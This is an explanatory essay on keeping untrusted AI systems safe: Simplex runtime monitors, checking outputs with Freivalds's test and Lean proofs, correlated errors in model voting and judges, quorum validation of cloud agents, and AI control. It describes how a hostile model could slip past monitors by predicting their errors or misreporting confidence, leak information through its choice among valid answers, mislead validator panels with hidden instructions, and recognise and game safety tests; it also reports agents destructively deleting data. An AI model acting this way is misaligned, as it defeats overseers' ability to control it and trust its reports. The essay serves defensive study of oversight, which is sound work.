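Real monitors make mistakes. The theoretical paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) derives how much of the Simplex guarantee still holds when the monitor errs.

Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions. If the unverified system proposes ten dangerous actions and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. Even a system that isn't hostile can cause this, because many AI planners routinely generate several candidates or try again after a refusal. The increase depends on how the mistakes are related. Retries add no risk if the monitor wrongly approves either all the dangerous candidates or none of them. If it never wrongly approves more than one, the chances add up, and 20 proposals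 make a failure certain.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor draw up the complete set of permitted actions from its own measurements, without relying on the system's proposals. The relevant error rate is then the chance that this set contains any dangerous action. They prove that this equals the highest chance any unverified system can have of getting a dangerous action through at that step. A dangerous action can go ahead only if it is in the set, and a system with full knowledge of the situation could pick one whenever the set contains one.

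Over a whole run, the chance of a safety violation is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the machine's true state ever falls outside the monitor's range of possible states, εₜ is the chance that the monitor's calculation goes wrong at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the backup and its safety proof. If the monitor computes the permitted set with a fixed, exact rule, every εₜ is zero. With Γ and η at 0.1% each, for example, the total risk would then be at most 0.2%. Classical Simplex is the special case in which the monitor has perfect information about the state and checks one proposal at a time, so only η remains.

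None of the three terms describes the unverified system, so the bound would stay the same even if a supplier updated the system every week or an attacker replaced it halfway through a run. This gives an operator a big advantage over relying on a clean record, which starts again with each update.

The safety argument can therefore be independent of the unverified system, but only under demanding conditions. The system must have no way to reach the controls except through the monitor. Its own reports must not weaken the monitor's checks. If the monitor skips a check whenever the model reports high confidence, a hostile model can report high confidence every time. The figure for Γ must also hold however the system behaves, so engineers who measure the monitor's errors with a well-behaved model in control cannot assume the same errors with a different model. The proof also assumes that someone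 can work out which actions are safe in each state, which may be the hardest part.

### What sensors cannot distinguish

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can do with imperfect sensors. Suppose a car is approaching the lorry at a speed that is safe on a dry road but not on a wet one. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows something dangerous on a wet road, and β the chance that it refuses to let the car continue on a dry one. Let δ measure how well the sensors can distinguish the two roads, from 0 if their readings follow the same pattern to 1 if they can always tell them apart. Then

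α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with a dry road, where the monitor lets the car continue with probability 1 − β. Changing the road from dry to wet can reduce that probability by at most δ, so on a wet road it is at least 1 − β − δ. The wet-road probability also cannot be more than α.

If δ is 0.2 and the operator will accept an α of at most 1%, β must be at least 79%, so the monitor would have to stop the car on about four out of five dry roads where it could safely have continued. Better software cannot lower that rate. The operator can instead fit better sensors, keep the car off the road in the rain, choose a speed that is safe on both surfaces, or let the backup take over.

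The limit applies to uncertainty that the engineers know about. If a sensor gives wrong readings and the engineers have not allowed for this, their figure for Γ is too low and the guarantee is false. Bansal and colleagues assume that all the sensors work.

### Nowhere to retreat, and dangers nobody listed

A backup needs a state in which the machine can safely remain. A car can usually stop, although robotaxis that stop in traffic create other dangers. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary. They say it also holds if the obstacles are moving away, but it does not cover a lorry coming towards a stopped car.

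The backup for an indispensable system has to provide the essential service itself, as Sha's slow sorting program does, because merely stopping the system would cause the interruption the operator is trying to avoid. For the sepsis model, that means having nurses who can still do the screening rounds.

A monitor also detects only the dangers its designers described. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated vehicles that received faulty orders to skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route that used too much fuel. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which watched for collisions and other driving hazards, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The vehicles completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor.

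Tsai and Hariri then added a check on whether the vehicle could still complete its mission, which raised the success rate to 73%. Better detection helps only if the fallback can act on the problem detected, however. In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback took over at some point but could not rescue the mission. It mostly kept to its lane and slowed down, which will not get a vehicle to a checkpoint it has missed.

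### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by sending emails, editing files and running code, can do harm that is much harder to measure than checkpoints or fuel.

Simplex suits the power company's model fairly well. A monitor can calculate whether a command would overload a line and whether a conventional controller could rebalance the network afterwards. Simplex suits the sepsis model badly, even though that model is a simpler system than an agent. The model's most dangerous failure is a missed alert, which gives the monitor no action to block. To detect a missed alert, the monitor would need its own estimate of the patient's risk, which is what the hospital wanted the model to provide.

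Some of an agent's actions do have a clear boundary. An operator can cap its spending, or let it edit a database as long as the operator can restore the data from a copy the agent cannot reach. "Recoverable" then means someone can undo the change. But nobody can unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, and no instrument can measure whether an email is misleading or code contains a hidden back door. The monitor has to judge such cases, often with another model's help, and it will sometimes be wrong.

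Wan and colleagues' result on repeated attempts is important for agents because they often try again after a refusal. If the monitor wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions, a limit of two attempts keeps the risk at each decision to 10% at most, provided the agent cannot predict the monitor's mistakes. An agent that can predict them needs only one attempt. The proof also covers only a single gate in front of the controls. An agent with separate access to email, files and a web browser has several gates, and each could approve a harmless-looking part of a harmful plan. Wan and colleagues note that a system with several gates would need a new analysis.

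*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use language and vision models. The models would help turn camera images and instructions into an explicit description of objects, positions and rules, which conventional software could then check. They would not control the machine directly. Mistakes in perception carry over into the description, so if the model leaves out a pedestrian, the later checks may approve a plan that assumes the road is empty. The paper recommends that components report when they are uncertain, which would help with honest errors but not with a model that misreports its uncertainty.

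Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, go further and argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions at all. They work for MSBAI, the company that built the GURU system, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their reasons are still good: a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and a second model that checks it may have the same blind spots. In their design, language models help people express what they want and review evidence, while fixed rules and validated physics calculations decide whether an action is safe.

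Simplex can work for satellites and reactors because engineers have reliable equations for how they behave. There are no such equations for the contents of an email. An operator could use Simplex to control an agent's spending or its access to a database, but would need another way to check what the agent writes.

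## Checking the output instead of trusting the system

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits, no matter who filled it in. For work like this, an operator can let an untrusted system find the answer and only check the result. The operator has to trust only the check, much as Simplex relies only on the monitor and the backup.

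How much work is easier to check than to do is partly an open mathematical question. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. If it can, then a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal one, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Most experts expect that it can't, in which case some problems will always have answers that are easier to check than to find.

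### Checking a matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, that is a trillion multiplications.

The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with much less computation. Suppose an untrusted system reports that A × B = C. The operator tosses a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones (a vector), then compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is correct, the two always match. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each time takes n² multiplications.

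Take a small example, with semicolons between the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

Suppose the system returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), the two sides are (22, 50) and (22, 51), so they differ and reveal the error. If r is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the test misses the error. The test catches this error whenever the second coin gives a one, which is half the time.

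A wrong answer has at most a one-half chance of passing a single round. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. With all the other coins fixed, changing the jth coin from zero to one changes the gap between the two sides in row i, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two results. Twenty rounds with fresh coins reduce that chance to at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million.

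| Task, for matrices of size 10,000 | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Finding the product by the usual method | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| One round of Freivalds's test | 300,000,000 |
| Twenty rounds | 6,000,000,000 |

Twenty rounds take less than 1% of the computation that the original calculation took. If the operator picks each number in r from a million possible values instead of two, one round is enough, because at most one value in a million can hide the error.

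A faster multiplication method would narrow the gap but not close it. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists, among the results of October 2026, an OpenAI method that takes roughly n^2.25 steps. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof, published that November, that any method built from the four basic arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which makes the October method essentially the best possible. At size 10,000 that minimum is 500 million, still more than the 300 million for a single round of checking.

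The one-half limit applies to every possible wrong answer, including one that a saboteur designed, so it is much stronger than a coverage figure from tests with accidental faults. But if the system can predict r, it can return a wrong matrix that passes, so the operator should toss the coins after the answer arrives and toss them again for each new attempt. If the system submits 1,000 wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes twenty rounds is about 1 in 1,000, and ten more rounds bring it back to about one in a million. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Most scientific software rounds its numbers, so the operator has to tolerate small differences, and the check can then miss small errors.

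Even a very unreliable system is useful if checking its answers takes much less work than producing them. If the operator redoes the calculation whenever an answer fails the check, and a share q of answers is wrong, the average work per answer is the check plus q times the full calculation. With twenty rounds of checking, the operator saves work as long as fewer than 99.4% of the answers are wrong. OpenAI's mathematical model solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity, yet the October release covered 372 major open problems.

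### Answers that come with evidence

Most answers have no equivalent of Freivalds's test, but the system can sometimes help others check its work. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, extra information that lets a simple program confirm the answer.

Suppose a hospital wants to divide its nurses into two teams, and certain pairs of nurses must not work together. If a division exists, the two team lists are the certificate, and the checker only has to confirm that no forbidden pair shares a team. If none exists, the program can return a ring with an odd number of nurses in which each must be kept apart from the next. With three nurses who must all stay apart, for example, two would have to share a team. Mathematicians have proved that every impossible case contains such a ring, so the hospital can check the program's answer either way. The checker is a few lines long,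 and engineers can verify it once, however often the supplier updates the main program.

Often only one of the two possible answers is easy to check. A nurse can check the sepsis model's alerts by examining the patients it flags, but to rule out missed cases the hospital would have to examine all the other patients too.

A formal proof is the most general kind of certificate. The author writes each step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking requires no mathematical insight and doesn't depend on where the proof came from. In Lean, the best-known system of this kind, a small core program called the kernel determines whether a proof is accepted.

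Without a checker, verifying a proof can take almost as much expertise as finding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he has given up on fully understanding some famous results in his own field, and writes that readers sometimes have to trust the authors. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, according to Anthropic. In August 2026 Claude produced a version that Lean can check, working largely on its own for eleven days. Formalising a proof takes a lot of extra work, but the untrusted system can do it.

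### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. By October it was releasing major results with Lean proofs. One result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard.

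The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold (for example, "x is true, or y is false, or z is true"). The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. A proposed choice is easy to check, but trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

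Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no c works. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Anthropic published its own refutation, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) explains that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Anthropic also formalised its result in Lean.

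Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof, but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Nobody had to decide whether OpenAI's model was honest or how it had found the algorithm. Besides the Lean proof, there were simpler proofs that two researchers had already posted. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page version, with ChatGPT's help but mainly with their own ideas (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

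Other machine-checked results of 2026 include OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Scientific American commented that certification in Lean almost guarantees correctness. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted the proof and no human has read it.

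A correct proof may still not show people why the result is true. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. An operator who only needs the answer can skip such study.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Novaknown reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (about 13%) from OpenAI's October release, the formal statement was not the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. That is too many to ignore, even though every proof may have been valid for the statement in its file.

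Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, but this is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that, for one collection of ten results, a reader has to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The reader must also check the axioms, the assumptions that the proof takes for granted, because a system that can add its own axioms can prove anything. Lean also lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" and continue, so the reader must make sure that no gaps remain. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no such gaps, as Anthropic documents in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

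Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read OpenAI's formal statement about 3-SAT and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one, according to a passage from Anthropic's paper that Novaknown quotes in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). This doesn't make the Lean proof less valid, but a reader who relies on the printed version is trusting those models to have compared the two correctly. An operator can avoid this problem by writing the formal statement first and accepting only a proof of exactly that statement.

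Even a requirement written as its author intended may not capture what people wanted. If a hospital asks for a rota in which every ward has a nurse, a program can meet the requirement by putting one nurse on three wards at once. The sorting example in Sha's account of Simplex has the same problem, because an empty list counts as sorted. The verified layer therefore also stops the fast program from deleting items.

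The 3-SAT algorithm shows how large this gap can be. It would not help someone who wanted faster scheduling software. Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Ben Recht, who writes about applied mathematics, argues in *Galactus the Devourer* (2026) that complexity theory is the best example of a field whose researchers solved its formal puzzles and forgot the problem behind them. This is harsh, since the hypothesis was a theoretical question and the answer settles it. But an operator who rewards a system for meeting a formal target should expect results that meet the target and have little practical use.

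The checker may also have a bug. An honest author is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but a hostile system could search for one and would need to find it only once. Bugs are easier to find in a small kernel, and several checkers are better than one if different people wrote them. If they all copied the same mistaken rule, that would be another common-mode failure.

### Code that passes its tests

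Programmers usually check code by running it on sample inputs, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Passing tests on a good sample is still useful evidence against accidental faults, but not against a logic bomb that only one untested input would trigger.

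Code can also pass all its tests and still be insecure. Suppose an AI writes a program to display patients' records, and the tests check only that each request returns the right record. The program will pass even if it never checks who is asking. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, which occur when software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the crashes and other failures that automated tools look for. The tests also wouldn't reveal whether the program was too slow for a busy ward or too tangled for the hospital's staff to maintain.

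Formal verification proves that a program has a given property for every possible input, instead of testing it on a sample. It used to take experts years, so few projects could afford it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that others had missed for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what the computer runs, so they also account for faults introduced during compilation.

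This is a big improvement for anyone who has to use code from an untrusted model, because the model can supply the proof along with the code. But the proof covers only the properties someone has written down. If nobody thought to require that the records program check who is asking, the proof won't cover that check.

### Correct answers with side effects

Checking the answer does not show what else the system did while producing it. A model could return a correct matrix product and also send patients' data to a stranger, delete a file or run up a large computing bill. The operator has to prevent this by containing the model, for example by running it on a computer with no outside connection and copying out only the answer.

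The answer itself can also leak information when several answers are correct. If 1,024 rotas all meet the hospital's requirements, the model's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A month of daily rotas can carry 300 bits, enough for a password. The hospital can prevent this by asking for the first valid rota in alphabetical order, but checking that no earlier one exists may be much harder than checking that the rota is valid.

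The system can also return answers that fail the check, or refuse to answer. Checking cannot supply a usable answer in either case, so the operator still needs a fallback for work that cannot wait.

### Which work to leave with the system

The common uses of AI differ greatly in how much an operator can check.

| Job | What the operator can check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | every step, by program | whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
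| Code | sample inputs, by testing; some properties on all inputs, by proof | requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Translation | names, numbers and doses, by program; meaning, by someone who reads both languages | shades of meaning, or nearly everything if nobody reads both languages |
| Medical advice | doses and drug interactions, against reference tables; some diagnoses, by further tests | conditions that nobody thought to test for |
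| Strategy | arithmetic and quoted facts | whether another plan would have worked better |

Formal proofs and exact calculations are the safest work to leave with an untrusted system. Code is the next safest, if the operator can state the important requirements precisely. A hospital with bilingual staff can easily check a translated leaflet, but without them checking is nearly impossible.

Medical advice is harder to check because the outcome is often delayed and ambiguous. A patient may recover despite bad advice or die despite good advice, so a doctor learns little from one case. Strategic advice is harder still to check, because a company follows one plan, waits years for the result and never sees how the alternatives would have turned out. An adviser with its own aims could bias a company's plans for a long time without saying anything that anyone could prove false.

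An operator who must keep an untrusted system should therefore shift it to work nearer the top of this table and give the work at the bottom to people or to a system with better evidence that it can be trusted. This can conflict with the reason for keeping the system, because an organisation's most essential work may also be the hardest to check. Dividing a job often helps. For example, the system can calculate the cost of three plans, an accountant can verify the figures, and managers can choose between the plans. The managers should also draw up the list of plans themselves, because a system that decides which options they see can influence their choice even if every figure is correct.

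The harm a wrong output could do matters as well as how easily the output can be checked. A hospital can use an untrusted model's canteen menus with hardly any checking, but not its drug doses. When mistakes would be harmful and fixed rules can't check the work, the operator has to rely on the judgement of another AI model or a human reviewer, and both make mistakes.

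## Experiments in which one program checks another

When fixed rules can't check a system's work, an operator can give the same work to a second program and compare the answers. The comparison reveals a mistake only if the second program doesn't make it too. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the operator takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that teams working this way would make different mistakes. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and describes new experiments with it, now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

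The case for N-version programming depends on multiplying the programs' small failure rates together, which is valid only if they fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared every result with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

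Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one version from the University of California failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. Another Virginia version shared 325 failures with the same California version. A majority vote among these three versions would therefore have lacked a correct majority on at least 325 inputs, slightly more than the 323 on which the best single version failed.

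The programmers had misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggested that programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, the faults in two well-tested programs may be more alike than those in two poorly tested ones.

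The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Still, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though by less than it would if versions failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish that two versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

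Two programs can also be useful without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the flaps and slats, and if their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew continue with backup procedures. Swedish railways around Gothenburg used a similar comparison, which turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. A disagreement doesn't reveal which program is wrong, so comparing them works only where the operator has a safe fallback. Comparison also can't detect a mistake that both programs make. A backup running the same software will usually repeat the primary system's mistake, as happened when Britain's primary and backup air traffic systems both failed in 2023.

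### Components that send false messages

Voting has another weakness if the components exchange answers among themselves. A broken or hostile computer may send "open the valve" to one neighbour and "close the valve" to another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) how many sound components are needed to overcome this.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, it must be what he ordered. This is impossible to guarantee with only two lieutenants if one of the three generals is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports having heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell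 which, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant really did hear "retreat", and by the same reasoning he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and only one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision. In general, a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so tolerating ten liars takes 31 members. Lamport and colleagues prove that a solution exists for any number of liars if the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them.

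An operator who collects all the answers on one trusted computer has an easier problem, because no program can then send different answers to different recipients. If at most f programs are faulty, running 2f + 1 ensures that the correct ones are a majority. But both formulas assume that the operator knows an upper limit on the number of faulty programs. If someone runs 31 copies of one compromised model, all 31 may give false answers. Signatures wouldn't expose those answers, since they only prove who sent a message.

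### How shared errors undo a vote

Suppose every model on a panel gets 10% of questions wrong. The table shows how often most of the panel is wrong, first if the models' errors are independent, then if all the models fail together on 8% of the questions and make their other errors independently.

| Models voting | Independent errors | Shared errors on 8% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
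| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 8.0% |

Voting almost eliminates errors when the models err independently, but adding models cannot bring the error rate in the right-hand column below 8%. On the questions behind that 8%, the whole panel agrees on the wrong answer, so the operator gets no warning.

Real language models appear closer to the right-hand column. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models can't fully explain the vote's lower score, since a majority vote of 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of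 the time would be correct on about 98% of questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with more models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

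Models from the same company made more similar errors, as expected. More worryingly, so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since any model may choose a plausible wrong answer. Whatever the cause, a checker that makes the same errors as the system it checks is less likely to catch them.

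### Models that judge other models

Kim and colleagues then had models mark each other's answers, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

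Shared errors can greatly reduce safety even if the judge is good. If a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong, a judge gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent, the judge will approve about one in 30 of the model's wrong answers. If the judge's errors instead all fall on questions the model also gets wrong, and the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge will approve one in five. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so the operator can't tell from accuracy alone how good a checker it will be.

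Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. For the hospital, this would mean running the sepsis model and its proposed checker on the records of past patients with established diagnoses and counting how many of the model's misses the checker would have caught.

### A panel that votes on infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a voting scheme for AI agents that manage an organisation's cloud computers. In one example, an agent must free disk space on a database. It finds a backup folder named "active", wrongly concludes that the folder holds backups still in progress, and deletes the only restore points in use. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid, so ordinary access controls let it through. A Byzantine agreement protocol would also fail, because it would only ensure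 that every computer carried out the same command.

Under He and Yu's scheme, the agent can only propose changes. It submits each proposal with a record of what it observed, and a panel of AI validators votes on it. The validators have read-only access, come from different model families and take different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes need stronger approval, and some validators can veto. A separate gate carries out the change only after checking the signed votes.

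He and Yu tested the scheme on 500 scenarios involving databases, access permissions and similar matters. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. Voting typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds. However, the safety results exclude the ambiguous scenarios, which were probably the hardest to judge. He and Yu also work for OpenKedge, whose platform the scheme extends. Other researchers would need to repeat the test on changes from real companies.

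Their method at least takes shared errors seriously. If two validators each make a wrong judgement with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The same formula applies to the hospital. Suppose two sepsis models each miss 20% of cases, and nurses respond to an alert from either one. Together the models miss 4% of cases if ρ is 0, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1. The second model also adds false alarms unless ρ is 1, when it adds nothing. He and Yu estimate ρ from past mistakes. When validators share a model family and there is no better evidence, He and Yu assume a high correlation, up to 1, which is a sensible default.

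The correlation between validators' errors may be far higher during an attack than an estimate based on accidental errors. All the validators read the proposal and its evidence, so an attacker can hide instructions there that mislead every model on the panel. He and Yu include this attack in their threat model. Model families may respond differently to the same text, but the attacker can keep trying variants until one works on enough of the models.

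### AI control

Researchers in AI control estimate how much harm a model could do if it were looking for an opportunity, rather than how likely it is to be hostile, and try to keep that harm at an acceptable level. This worst-case assumption covers only the model's aims. An operator still has to estimate its abilities, because no safeguard could hold against an adversary with unlimited skill.

The operator also aims to keep most of the model's usefulness, since otherwise it could eliminate the harm by switching the model off. Suppose a company sends the riskiest 5% of its tasks to an older model that it trusts more but that does them only half as well. If all tasks are equally valuable, the company loses 2.5% of the value and removes the newer model's best opportunities for sabotage. This works only if the company can identify the risky tasks beforehand.

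Control uses three broad means, which an operator would normally combine:

- Restriction includes sealing agents off from the outside world, removing dangerous knowledge, and choosing models no more capable than the task requires, according to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research priorities. The survey mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.
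- Review puts a more trusted model, a person or both between the strong model and the consequences of its actions. The trusted model is usually weaker.
- Escalation determines what follows a suspicious action. As UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes AI developers combining layers of safeguards during training, at release and in use, so that the failure of one does limited damage. This protection depends on how similar the layers are. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.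 A flaw from shared training data could then affect both the agent and its monitor.

The two therefore call for independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy. *Singapore Consensus 2026* calls the trustworthiness of monitors a core gap in the research, because nobody has verified the aims of the overseeing models either. It also warns that better oversight methods may help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. An operator faces a smaller version of this risk if good monitoring leads it to put off finding a replacement.

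Control may also become harder. Researchers at UK AISI, which tests new models before their release, have been tracking the properties that make it possible to catch an agent's misbehaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Tests that the model recognises

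Good test results are weak evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that some AI models can do this and change their behaviour accordingly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

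*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from one artificial task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work.

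However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

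These findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the test's purpose rather than to the fact that it was being tested. If so, correcting test results by a fixed amount would not work, because the error would depend on the purpose each model inferred for each test.

If a model can recognise tests, the operator may greatly underestimate how often it does harm. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It would do harm about once in 1,000 tests, so the operator would estimate a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests would make the operator more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

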